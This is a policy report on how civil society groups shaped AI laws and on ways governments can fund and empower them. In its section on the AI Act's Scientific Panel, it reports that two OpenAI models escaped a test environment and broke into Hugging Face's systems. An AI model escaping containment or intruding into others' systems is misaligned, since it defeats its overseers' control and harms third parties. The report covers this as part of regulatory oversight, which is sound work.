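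After their governors objected, both states dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the part that could have stopped a company from doing something profitable. The maximum fine also fell at least tenfold, assuming a model covered by SB 1047 cost at least $100 million in computing. New York's groups did slightly better than California's because they kept the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 helped them by showing that a state could regulate frontier developers, but hurt them by giving Hochul a ready-made weaker text.

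### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors wanted this because they feared having to follow 50 sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI.

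Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Public Citizen, the children's group Common Sense Media and more than 100 other organisations campaigned against the moratorium. So did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who did not want Congress to take away their states' powers. Steve Bannon, who is on the right, also attacked it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it too, so the AI industry was not united.

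Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the decisive senator. Her state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium, with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. Critics, including many of the groups, argued that the exceptions would not work. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

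The margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium was clearly going to lose by the time of the vote and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The groups probably contributed most in the last two days, when they gave Blackburn's office and her supporters specific reasons to distrust the compromise. Without the groups, the governors and attorneys general would still have objected, but they might have accepted a deal with exceptions. Public opinion also mattered, since few senators wanted to explain why they had blocked child-safety laws to please technology companies.

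Blocking a proposal is also less permanent than passing a law. Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the defence bill later in 2025. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The Digital Omnibus

European groups had to defend rules they had already won when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, a package of amendments to the AI Act and to data-protection and data-sharing law. The AI part would delay the duties for high-risk systems and extend some of the lighter treatment of small firms to companies with up to 750 employees. It would also remove the requirement that a company register its system in a public database if it decides the system is not high-risk even though it falls within a listed category. Without that requirement, outsiders might never learn that the company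 had exempted itself.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO. Civil society groups worked through 300 pages of proposals, and 470 organisations signed a wider protest against the EU weakening its social, environmental and digital laws (European AI & Society Fund, *Standing up for safeguards*, 2026). In April 2026, 41 signatories led by EDRi asked legislators to reject the AI amendments altogether.

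The groups failed to stop amendments to the EU's AI Act that delayed the rights assessments they had won in 2023. The Parliament and the national governments agreed on the amendments on 7 May, and the Parliament approved them on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*. The amendments took effect in July. Uuk reports that the assessments will now be compulsory from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

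Industry lobbying only partly explains the delay. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) also cites doubts about whether the EU could publish its guidance in time. The technical standards were late too. Even politicians who liked the original Act had a reason to vote for the amendments, because rejecting them would have forced companies to obey the high-risk rules from August 2026 without knowing in detail how to comply.

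The groups did better on narrower points. In March the European AI & Society Fund reported early signs that the Parliament would keep the database requirement in a looser form, and the final deal restored it. But the EU's data-protection authorities had also asked legislators to keep it, and may have had more influence than EDRi. Groups such as AlgorithmWatch supported the new ban on fake nude images, but legislators acted mainly because of a scandal in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images.

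### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled a company that could take investors' money. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new corporation but lost control of the business.

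The attorneys general of California and Delaware both had to accept the plan. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's supervises charities incorporated there, as OpenAI was. Public Citizen had been writing to California's attorney general about OpenAI since January 2024. In 2025 dozens of California foundations, charities and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned the same office to protect the nonprofit's assets. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers sent both attorneys general an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. Encode filed a brief supporting Musk, who was suing OpenAI to stop the plan.

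On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead on 28 October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must put its mission before shareholders' interests.

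This is the strongest case of a change in company conduct, because OpenAI announced a plan, faced opposition to a specific part of it and reversed that part. The attorneys general deserve most of the credit because they had the legal power. But the deal was unusual and technical, and the groups supplied legal arguments and made a quiet approval politically harder. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which made a low valuation difficult to defend. OpenAI's own account may give civic leaders too much credit, since a company would rather say it had listened than that two attorneys general had forced it to change course.

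The groups got only part of what they wanted. Public Citizen and the Californian coalition wanted an independent organisation to hold the charitable assets, but when the deal closed, the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, under which returns above a certain level would have gone to the nonprofit. The foundation's control will matter only if its directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, are willing to overrule the company.

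### Failures and other explanations

Some campaigns had no visible effect on their target. No leading developer announced a pause in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Consumer groups supported the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from AI, but the Commission dropped it in February 2025. In July 2025 more than 90 organisations published a rival to Trump's AI Action Plan, according to AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*. The rival plan came out just before the official one, too late to change it, though it may have helped the groups work together later.

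Public opinion alone cannot explain this record, because most people favoured regulation both when the groups won and when they lost. Californians supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Opinion seems to matter more when legislators have to vote publicly on a simple question, as they did on the moratorium. By contrast, few voters knew that the third draft of the Code of Practice had moved discrimination to an optional list.

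Incidents better explain when legislators act than what they write into law. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have led the EU to regulate chatbots, the companies that sell them or the underlying models. Groups that had already prepared proposals were better placed to influence that choice than those that started afterwards. The same was true of the Grok scandal, when legislators had only a few months to define which images and tools to ban.

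The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that lawmakers acted on their own views. Wiener, Bores and Blackburn were already sympathetic, and each might have done something similar without the groups. The groups' influence on such allies is visible mostly in details, such as who counts as a whistleblower or how soon a company must report an incident. Changing opponents' minds would be better evidence of influence, and the groups have changed few. Newsom is the closest to an exception, but he signed SB 53 only after the parts of SB 1047 that developers most disliked had been dropped.

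## How can governments fund groups that criticise them?

The American economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument for public funding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise more readily than millions of people who each stand to lose a little, even if the total loss exceeds the total gain.

Suppose a change to an EU law would earn five firms €100 million each and cost each of the EU's 450 million people €2. The firms would gain €500 million and the public would lose €900 million. A €10 million lobbying campaign that raised the chance of the change by 20 percentage points would be worth €20 million to each firm, so any one of them would have reason to pay for the whole campaign alone.

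An opposing campaign of the same size would cost about two cents a person if everyone paid. But no single person's contribution would affect the result, and people who paid nothing would benefit just as much if the campaign succeeded. If only one person in a thousand contributed, each would have to give about €22, eleven times what the change would cost them.

A government can get around this problem by collecting the two cents as tax. Some people also give to causes without expecting to profit, and one rich donor can pay for everybody. AI safety groups have found several rich donors, so Olson's argument is stronger for digital-rights and consumer groups.

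### The case against paying critics

One objection is that taxpayers should not have to pay for opinions they reject. In 1976 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to fund outside groups at its hearings without clear approval from Congress. It called such funding a "direct transfer of public money to support a private viewpoint", one that no elected representative controlled. Boyer (1981) quotes the refusal in *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings*, a study of the best-known American attempt at such funding.

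John Gardner, the former head of the campaign group Common Cause, warned that agencies paying their own critics could "create a class of kept critics" and damage the independence of the whole movement. The libertarian magazine Reason used his phrase as the title of a hostile article, *Kept Critics* (1981).

Supporters reply that the public already subsidises the companies on the other side. Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the late 1970s, pointed out that companies could deduct the cost of arguing before his agency from their taxable income. At the 1979 corporate tax rate of 46%, the Treasury bore nearly half of that cost. But any company can take a deduction, whatever its opinions, whereas someone has to choose who gets a grant, and that choice caused most of the trouble with the schemes below.

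### Finance Watch and the consumer bodies

In 2010 the European Parliament was working on new financial rules after the banking crisis, and the financial industry was flooding its members with requests for meetings. In July, 22 members published a call for a new organisation to argue the other side. They came from five of the seven political groups, according to Kastner (2016) in *Partners in advocacy for financial reforms*. The Greens among them feared that without independent experts, politicians would either avoid difficult reforms or fall back on "emotions and populist reflexes" (Greens/EFA).

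Some of the 22 then paid for a six-month project to find out whether such a body could work. Finance Watch's *About us* reports more than 120 meetings before the founding assembly in June 2011. The European Commission had its own reason to help, because some civil society groups thought industry had too much influence on the Commission's proposals.

After an open call, the Commission gave operating grants from 2012 to 2015 to Finance Watch and to BETTER FINANCE, which represents savers and small investors. These grants covered the groups' general running costs. From 2016 the Commission gave them action grants, which pay for an agreed programme of work. A 2017 regulation named both groups as recipients until the end of 2020 (European Parliament (2017)). They still had to apply to the Commission, which set each year's amount and could pay no more than 60% of their eligible costs.

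| Period | Finance Watch | BETTER FINANCE |
|---|---|---|
| May–December 2017 | €629,059 | €292,394 |
| 2018 | €1,100,000 | €390,553 |
| 2019 | €957,899 | €410,000 |
| 2020 (maximum) | €1,043,048 | €410,000 |

These figures, from the European Commission's *Evaluation report of the Union programme to support specific activities* (2020), add up to €5.2 million. Agence Europe's *European Commission gives positive assessment of work of Finance Watch* gives the amount set aside as €6 million.

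The 60% limit makes a group find other supporters, but it also makes the loss of a supporter more expensive. A group at the limit that loses €100,000 in private donations can lose another €150,000 from the EU, because the Commission matches each private euro with up to €1.50. Finance Watch was roughly at the limit in 2019 and got most of its other money from one Swiss conservation foundation.

The Commission ran the programme and also assessed it, judging that it had generally met its aims. Its contractor received 179 survey responses and interviewed 25 people, who thought the grants had improved financial policy. Legislators adopted some of the two groups' amendments to a law on EU-wide personal pensions, though the Commission conceded that nobody can credit a legal text to a single organisation. The contractor found little independent writing about either group, so it relied heavily on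 the groups' own reports.

The grants did not stop Finance Watch from criticising EU policy. In 2018, when it received its largest grant of the period, it published an assessment of the EU's financial reforms called "Ten Years After: Back to Business as Usual". Nobody can tell whether the assessment would have been harsher without the money. But the Commission also found that neither group could do the same work without EU grants. BETTER FINANCE (2025) approvingly quotes a later evaluation in which 78% of respondents thought the group's results would have been impossible without EU-level funding. A politician who wanted to silence the group could see that figure as a reason to cut its funding.

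The EU has supported general consumer groups for longer. BEUC receives an operating grant and fees from its national members. ANEC, which represents consumers on the committees that write technical standards, gets nearly all its core funding from the EU and the European Free Trade Association. Under a 2012 regulation, a consumer body seeking money for standards work must be nonprofit and independent of business, and national consumer organisations in at least two-thirds of EU countries must have asked it to represent them. None of these conditions concerns the group's opinions.

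Core funding still leaves gaps. ANEC, for example, needed a grant from the European AI & Society Fund for its work on AI standards. An AI equivalent of Finance Watch would help with this kind of work and need not be expensive. The two finance groups could together receive at most €1.45 million in 2020, about a seventh of what Meta declares for lobbying in Brussels.

### Payment after the event in California

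California pays outside critics who intervene in cases before its Public Utilities Commission, but only after they have made a useful contribution. The commission decides how much electricity and gas companies may charge. The groups that intervene can include organisations that represent household customers with environmental concerns, according to LPDD's *California PUC's Intervenor Compensation Program*.

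A group first gives notice that it intends to claim payment and shows that taking part would cause it financial hardship. It then submits evidence, questions the company's witnesses and proposes changes. Once the commission has ruled, the group sends in a record of its hours and expenses. The commission decides whether the group made a "substantial contribution" to the ruling, which is possible even if it adopted only part of what the group wanted. If so, it approves payment at market rates for the useful work. The company pays and recovers the cost through its customers' bills. Each customer pays a tiny amount, as in Olson's example, and cannot opt out.

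CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists claims pending in January 2026, including two from opposite sides of the same case. The Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, which opposes keeping California's last nuclear plant open, claimed $381,665, and Californians for Green Nuclear Power claimed $52,273. The commission can reduce or reject either claim, but the rules evidently don't require groups to share a point of view.

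The list also shows the main drawback, which is that groups can wait a long time to be paid. The Utility Reform Network filed a claim for $3.09 million in February 2025, and 11 months later it was still with the commission's staff. A group needs large reserves to wait that long, and it may never get the money. Paying groups for contributing to a ruling also discourages them from making demands that the commission is sure to reject. A group that wanted to close an entire industry, for example, would have trouble claiming its costs.

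California runs a separate scheme that pays groups to challenge insurance prices. Consumer Watchdog received $1.43 million in 2025, nearly everything the scheme awarded that year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The group's founder, Harvey Rosenfield, wrote the law that created the scheme. An insurers' association told PropertyCasualty360 (2026) that Consumer Watchdog had a "monopoly on this cash cow" and that the payments rewarded delay. The association's members pay for the challenges, so it has an interest in ending them. But having one dominant recipient is a problem even if its work is good, because officials hear only one version of the consumer's case. The state's insurance commissioner has proposed clearer rules on what counts as a substantial contribution and wants to spread the money among more groups.

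A similar scheme for AI would suit decisions that officials have to justify in writing. Illinois could pay groups that improve its standards for auditors, and the European Commission could pay for useful comments on its guidelines for the AI Act. Even modest payments would have helped the groups that struggled to follow the drafting of the Code of Practice. Such a scheme would do little for street campaigns or long research projects, and it would help only groups that officials allow to take part.

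### The Federal Trade Commission's failed experiment

The programme at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the clearest warning for anyone designing such a scheme. In 1975 Congress let the agency pay groups to take part when it wrote rules for whole industries. According to Reason magazine, House and Senate negotiators added the clause without hearings or a floor debate. Boyer found that the FTC had neither requested nor expected the power.

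A group qualified for money from the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) public participation programme if nobody else would adequately represent its interest, a fair decision required that interest to be represented, and the group could not afford to take part. Congress authorised $500,000 a year at first and $750,000 for 1979. GAO's *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979), an audit for Congress, projected that the FTC would award no more than $375,000 of the 1979 money and that running the programme would cost another $93,000. It also found the test of who could afford to take part too vague.

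The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection ran the programme. Its lawyers also investigated industries, drafted the proposed rules and argued for them at hearings, so they had a reason to fund groups that agreed with them. The FTC recognised this conflict of interest and set up a committee with staff from other offices to advise the bureau's director. But the director still made the decision, and several committee members came from the divisions that had drafted the rules.

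By 1979 the FTC was proposing rules on children's television advertising, used cars and funerals, and many businesses were furious. Reason cites testimony to Congress that supporters of more regulation had received 95% of the money awarded between November 1978 and May 1979. One recipient, the Council on Children, Media, and Merchandising, was essentially one man and received $185,839 over about three years. Consumers Union, which had a budget of nearly $24 million, shared $73,900 with another group for a single proceeding, arguing that it needed its income to publish its magazine.

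The 95% figure partly reflects the test for funding, which excluded most opponents of the rules because they were companies that could afford lawyers. Boyer also found that the paid groups did not simply repeat the agency's opinions. When the FTC proposed to allow more advertising of eyeglass prices, San Francisco Consumer Action used its grant to argue that the rule "may be worse than doing nothing", and two other funded groups attacked the FTC's research. Boyer judged the paid groups about as competent as the other participants but could not tell whether they had changed any rule. His data end in January 1979 and so miss much of the most disputed period.

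ACUS (1979), the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, thought the FTC was running the programme faithfully and efficiently. But in 1980 Congress limited any recipient to $75,000 per proceeding and $50,000 per year, and reserved a quarter of the money for small businesses. The programme remained in law, but the FTC stopped asking for money for it, according to Tobias in *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation*. Congress repealed the unused power in the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994*.

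Thirteen other federal agencies tried similar funding, and almost all had stopped by 1982. The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost its main programme partly by accident, when Congress in 1980 stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from paying participants and extended the ban to other agencies in the same spending bill. Tobias attributes this to a misunderstanding. The commission's office for public participation had been fully running for only a year. Other agencies had no explicit permission from Congress and relied on their general powers to fund participants, until a federal appeals court ruled in 1981 that the Food and Drug Administration had no power to do so.

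The FTC had spent just under $2 million in total. The small budget did not protect the programme, because its opponents objected more to who received the money than to the cost.

### Research grants for alignment

Governments find it easier to fund alignment research than advocacy, because they can use the results and researchers rarely campaign against ministers. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Recipients can get up to £1 million, and some also get computing power. The fund is about the size of one grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research.

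Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. This is less of a problem than a direct grant from a developer, because the institute chooses the projects. But a researcher who refuses company money on principle could not treat the fund as purely public money.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, that supports mathematical methods for proving that an AI system will stay within set limits. This is more ambitious than testing the system and hoping the tests cover every danger. ARIA can take this risk because Parliament created it to fund research that may well fail.

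Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has about €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027 but no separate budget for alignment. Researchers have to fit their ideas into broader calls for AI proposals, and most projects need partners in at least three countries. A university with a grants office can meet these requirements more easily than a nonprofit with ten staff.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy offered $20 million in 2023 for research on the safety of machine-learning systems. The first 11 projects received $10.9 million. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants in many fields, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress provided $8.75 billion instead, but researchers had spent months not knowing whether there would be money for new posts.

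These programmes help technical groups and universities but do almost nothing for EPIC, noyb or Homo Digitalis, whose work consists of complaints and lawsuits, sometimes against governments. Even a large alignment budget therefore supports only one part of civil society.

### The dispute over EU grants

Public funding for European groups can quickly become controversial. In early 2025, politicians from the centre-right European People's Party and parties further right accused the European Commission of paying environmental groups to lobby for its own climate policies. The grants came from LIFE, the EU's environment programme. In April the Commission admitted that some of the groups' work plans had included "undue lobbying activities". The same month, the EU's auditors criticised the lack of clear information about grants to nongovernmental organisations, which they put at €7.4 billion for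 2021 to 2023. Much of that money paid for work such as research and social services.

The dispute is partly about who wrote the work plans. In *Answer for question E-001011/25*, the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin (2025), told the Parliament that groups compete for operating grants by submitting proposals that describe their work. A group that proposes to lobby while the Commission pays its general running costs is using its freedom, but officials who ask a group to lobby particular legislators are using it to get around limits on themselves. A signed work plan may look the same in both cases, so officials have good reason to keep lists of lobbying targets out of grant agreements.

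In June 2025 the European Parliament approved a working group to examine EU funding of NGOs. It has 13 members and a chair from the European People's Party, according to *NGOs and Lobbying*, a study by the Patriots for Europe Foundation. The foundation belongs to a far-right political family that has been among the strongest critics of these NGOs. *NGOs and Lobbying* argues that large, professional organisations in Brussels crowd out smaller ones, and that dependence on EU money could turn watchdogs into "de facto instruments of institutional power".

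The point about size is fair. Finance Watch and BETTER FINANCE both have weaker membership in eastern Europe, and AI groups have the same gap. But cutting the grants would probably widen that gap, because the best-known organisations would find other donors most easily. The study also concedes that the working group's vague mandate puts civil society under suspicion by default. The European Parliament partly funds the Patriots for Europe Foundation, so the foundation is itself a good example of a publicly funded critic.

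How much a group would suffer from losing government funding depends on its other income. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, received a €290,000 operating grant for 2025, which was 5% of its funding (EPC), so it could carry on without the grant. Finance Watch got about 60% of its money from the EU in 2019 and would have had to dismiss much of its staff if it had lost that money. More varied funding does not necessarily mean fewer conflicts of interest, however, as the European Policy Centre also reports €290,000 from the energy company Equinor.

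The Commission's plan for the 2028–2034 budget, published in July 2025, adds to the uncertainty. LIFE would no longer be a separate programme. The programme that funds rights groups and the European Policy Centre would become part of AgoraEU, an €8.6 billion fund that also covers culture and media. The programme that funds consumer and financial groups would merge with others on customs, tax and statistics. Research would get much more money, with €175 billion proposed for the next Horizon Europe.

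A merger does not in itself cut the groups' funding, and the new funds could end up paying them more. But threats to a group's funding are easier to spot when it has its own budget line. Inside a large fund, it may lose its money when officials write the annual work programme. All 27 governments must agree on the budget and the Parliament must consent, so the groups' opponents have several chances to demand concessions.

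### What protects a recipient

The most useful protection for groups that criticise a government is a grant that lasts longer than a political dispute. The 2017 regulation guaranteed Finance Watch and BETTER FINANCE a place in the EU budget for almost four years, and removing them would have required another law. But it did not fix the amounts, and Finance Watch's grant fell by 13% between 2018 and 2019. Naming recipients in law also shuts out new groups. An open competition every four or five years, with yearly payments fixed in advance, would avoid both problems.

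An arm's-length board would have helped the FTC more than anything else. If people outside the agency had chosen the recipients, its opponents would have found it harder to claim that officials were rewarding their friends. Different institutions could appoint the board's members for fixed, staggered terms. ARIA has stronger protection than most public bodies because ministers cannot dissolve it until 2032, ten years after its founding law passed. Ministers still control its budget, however, and a legislature can refuse to fund any board.

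If a government allocates money by formula, officials don't have to choose between groups or judge their opinions. The European Parliament gives most of its money for political foundations according to how many seats their parties hold, so the Patriots for Europe Foundation can attack EU institutions without risking its grant. Civil society groups have no seats, but a government could match small donations instead. If it matched the first €100 from each supporter, a group with 2,127 supporters, as many as epicenter.works had in 2025, could receive up to €212,700. But this formula would favour groups with popular causes over those that do obscure technical work, such as METR, which would get very little. A government that wanted to support both kinds of group would need a separate fund for research.

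A levy on companies can make total funding less dependent on annual budgets. A bill in the California Legislature (2017) would have charged electricity companies according to their share of the state's demand and paid the money into an Intervenor Trust Fund. For AI, the EU could charge the 23 technology lobbyists that together declare €73 million a year in lobbying spending. A levy of 2% would raise €1.46 million, almost exactly the maximum available to Finance Watch and BETTER FINANCE in 2020. But companies already have reasons to declare too little, and the levy would give them another. Revenue from AI products would be harder to hide, but a group funded by a levy on it would lose income if its campaigns reduced the industry's sales.

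## What access and legal protection can governments give?

Governments can also strengthen outside groups without paying them, by giving them information, a place in official decisions and the right to sue. The best-known argument for this is Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), which proposes these measures so that regulators can cooperate with companies without serving the companies' interests.

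### Why add a third party?

Regulators often get better results by cooperating with a company than by punishing every small breach. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) borrows an example from political scientist John Scholz. A factory can look for ways to reduce pollution or evade the rules, and the regulator can overlook trivial breaches or enforce every rule strictly. If the factory makes an honest effort and the regulator is flexible, 100 tons of sulphur stay out of the air and the factory pays only $2 million. Either side could gain for a while by exploiting the other's goodwill, but if both do, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

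Cooperation can survive if the two sides expect to meet again, because each can then punish a betrayal. Suppose each side gets R when both cooperate and P when neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets S and the other gets T, with T > R > P > S. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round, which depends partly on how likely another round is. If both sides start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, cooperation is stable only if δ is greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these thresholds are 0.5 and 0.67, so δ must exceed 0.67. If an agency rotates its inspectors so that the same pair has only an even chance of meeting again, δ is at most 0.5 and cooperation breaks down.

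Agencies rotate inspectors because repeated meetings also make capture and bribery easier. Over time, a company can find out whether an official is corruptible, and each favour can lead to another. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that they prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired from the industry. Fewer prosecutions could reflect healthy cooperation or capture. Frontier AI has most of these features, with a few dozen officials overseeing a handful of developers. Rotation would be difficult because so few officials can judge a frontier model.

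Tripartism would keep the close relationship between the regulator and the company but add a public-interest group to observe it. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in their negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. It could spot a bad deal, object before anyone signed it and go to court if the regulator did nothing. It could also punish the regulator, for example by exposing its failure to act. A company would have to win over both the regulator and the group.

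The company might manage that, since groups can be corrupt or complacent too. Ayres and Braithwaite would have groups compete for the seat and share the regulator's information widely, so that a rival could expose a group that had become too friendly with industry. Even a group that stays away can have some influence. In the early 1980s, when one of them worked there, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for drafts and minutes, which showed the committee that it might still turn up.

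A zealous group could also use its right to sue to block sensible compromises. *Tripartism* cites the scholar Joel Rogers, who saw such behaviour as a sign of weakness. A group that may not exist next year has reason to take what it can now, while a secure group can show restraint. If Rogers was right, short grants make groups less willing to compromise. But security would not make a group compromise if it sincerely wants something the regulator cannot give. PauseAI, for example, wants a halt to frontier AI development, which no official applying the AI Act could grant.

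*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite called their own case "purely theoretical". Their closest real example was workplace safety in most Australian states, where union representatives gained powers to follow inspections and press for enforcement. Those representatives use the machines every day, whereas an advocacy group has never seen inside an AI developer's systems. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that legal rights achieve little for a party without information or resources.

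No AI law gives a group all three of these powers. Legislators have instead given out parts of them, usually to different people.

### Seats on official bodies

The AI Act gives outsiders seats on two advisory bodies. The Advisory Forum is for organisations with an interest in the law, while the Scientific Panel is for individual experts.

The Commission stopped taking applications for the Forum in September 2025 but did not announce its members until 1 June 2026. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out that the Forum therefore missed the discussions of high-risk systems and of the amendments to the Act. In April, 35 organisations and researchers had protested at the delay.

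Of more than 700 applicants, 174 got a place. Only 36 members, about 21%, represent registered nonprofits. ECNL treats this as the share of seats held by public-interest groups, but the real share could be lower because trade associations can also be nonprofits. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, but academics also count as non-commercial, so the Commission could meet this requirement without giving campaigners more seats.

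The Forum met for the second time on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Its members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, the Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese data company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Members then discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups. The Commission's account of the meeting, which took place fourteen months after applications closed, mentions no formal opinion.

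| | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 174, plus five permanent bodies | 60 |
| From nonprofits or civil society | 36 from registered nonprofits | A minority, number not stated |
| Others | 138 from academia, industry, start-ups and elsewhere | Mostly academics, some from public bodies and independent research |
| Main powers | Writes opinions on request and advises on standards | Warns of dangerous models and advises on testing |
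| Use by November 2026 | Early discussion of AI companions and agents | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |

The Forum generally gives advice when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for it. The Commission must consult the Forum before requesting new standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). But members have no right to see the regulator's files, and membership gives them no new right to sue.

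The main demand a seat places on a small group is staff time. The Commission expects members to attend plenary meetings, join subgroups and write contributions. If this took one day a week, it would use a fifth of a full-time post, and many groups had only one or two people to follow the Code of Practice. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) therefore asked donors to support the groups whose staff won seats.

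They also asked for a definition of civil society that would keep its seats from "longtermist" groups, which focus on existential risk, and from groups funded mainly by technology companies. Rights groups have reason to worry about losing scarce seats. But Ayres and Braithwaite relied on rivalry to keep the third party honest, and letting some groups exclude others would weaken that protection. Rivals could, for instance, ask whether technology companies' donations to the Center for Democracy and Technology affect the Forum's work.

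AI safety groups have more influence on the Scientific Panel. The European Commission appointed its experts for two years in a personal capacity, with no more than three from any one country. They include Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Iwańska and colleagues had asked for experts in human rights and sociology. The Commission's summary of the panel's expertise, however, lists cyberattacks and measuring computing power but does not mention discrimination.

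The Panel has already helped the AI Office question AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Panel later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the company had changed.

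Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, so Gleave cannot freely share what he learns with colleagues at FAR.AI, let alone with its critics. This protects trade secrets but prevents the wide sharing of information that tripartism depends on. Hobbhahn's position is also awkward, because Apollo needs access from the developers he helps the Commission oversee. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see such conflicts.

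### Standards committees

CEN and CENELEC, which write the technical standards for the AI Act, are private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. These bodies nominate experts to a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose working groups draft the standards. The national bodies then collect comments and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more.

A digital-rights group can ask to join its country's delegation or work through one of the European organisations that the EU recognises for this purpose, such as ANEC for consumers or ETUC for workers. These organisations can attend meetings and comment but cannot vote. Some national bodies charge a fee, but staff time usually costs far more, because the work takes years and requires someone who understands both AI and the drafting rules. A large company can pay an engineer to do this as part of the job.

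In a January 2025 count, Corporate Europe Observatory found that most of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies and only about a tenth from civil society. Civil society groups still have some power because the committee works by consensus, so its leaders have to try to resolve a sustained objection even if it comes from one expert. But this process favours people who attend every meeting, which few small groups can do.

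In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to finish the delayed AI standards. Small teams of experienced experts would complete some drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if it did well in an earlier one. Companies need the standards soon, but skipping the final vote takes away a late chance for civil society groups to object.

Governments could pay experts to represent the public, as the EU does through ANEC. Publishing working drafts and minutes would cost less, and would let a group follow 20 committees and join only the one or two that mattered most to it. The EU's highest court took a step in this direction in March 2024, when it ruled in a case brought by two nonprofits over toy-safety standards that the public interest required the Commission to release standards that form part of EU law.

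### Data, models and computing power

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nonprofit groups can request public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the platform's home country, often Ireland, decides whether they qualify.

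Universities with lawyers and secure computers can meet these conditions more easily than campaign groups can. Groups may have to sue even for access to public data. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, sued X for data on Germany's 2025 election. It won an emergency order that February, but the court dismissed the case in May for lack of urgency. X had also refused a request from AlgorithmWatch. In December the Commission, which can impose penalties that these groups cannot, fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

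The law covers only chatbots that are part of a platform or search engine of that size, such as Grok on X. The law gives METR no right to examine a new model before release. Even the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand models and depends on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

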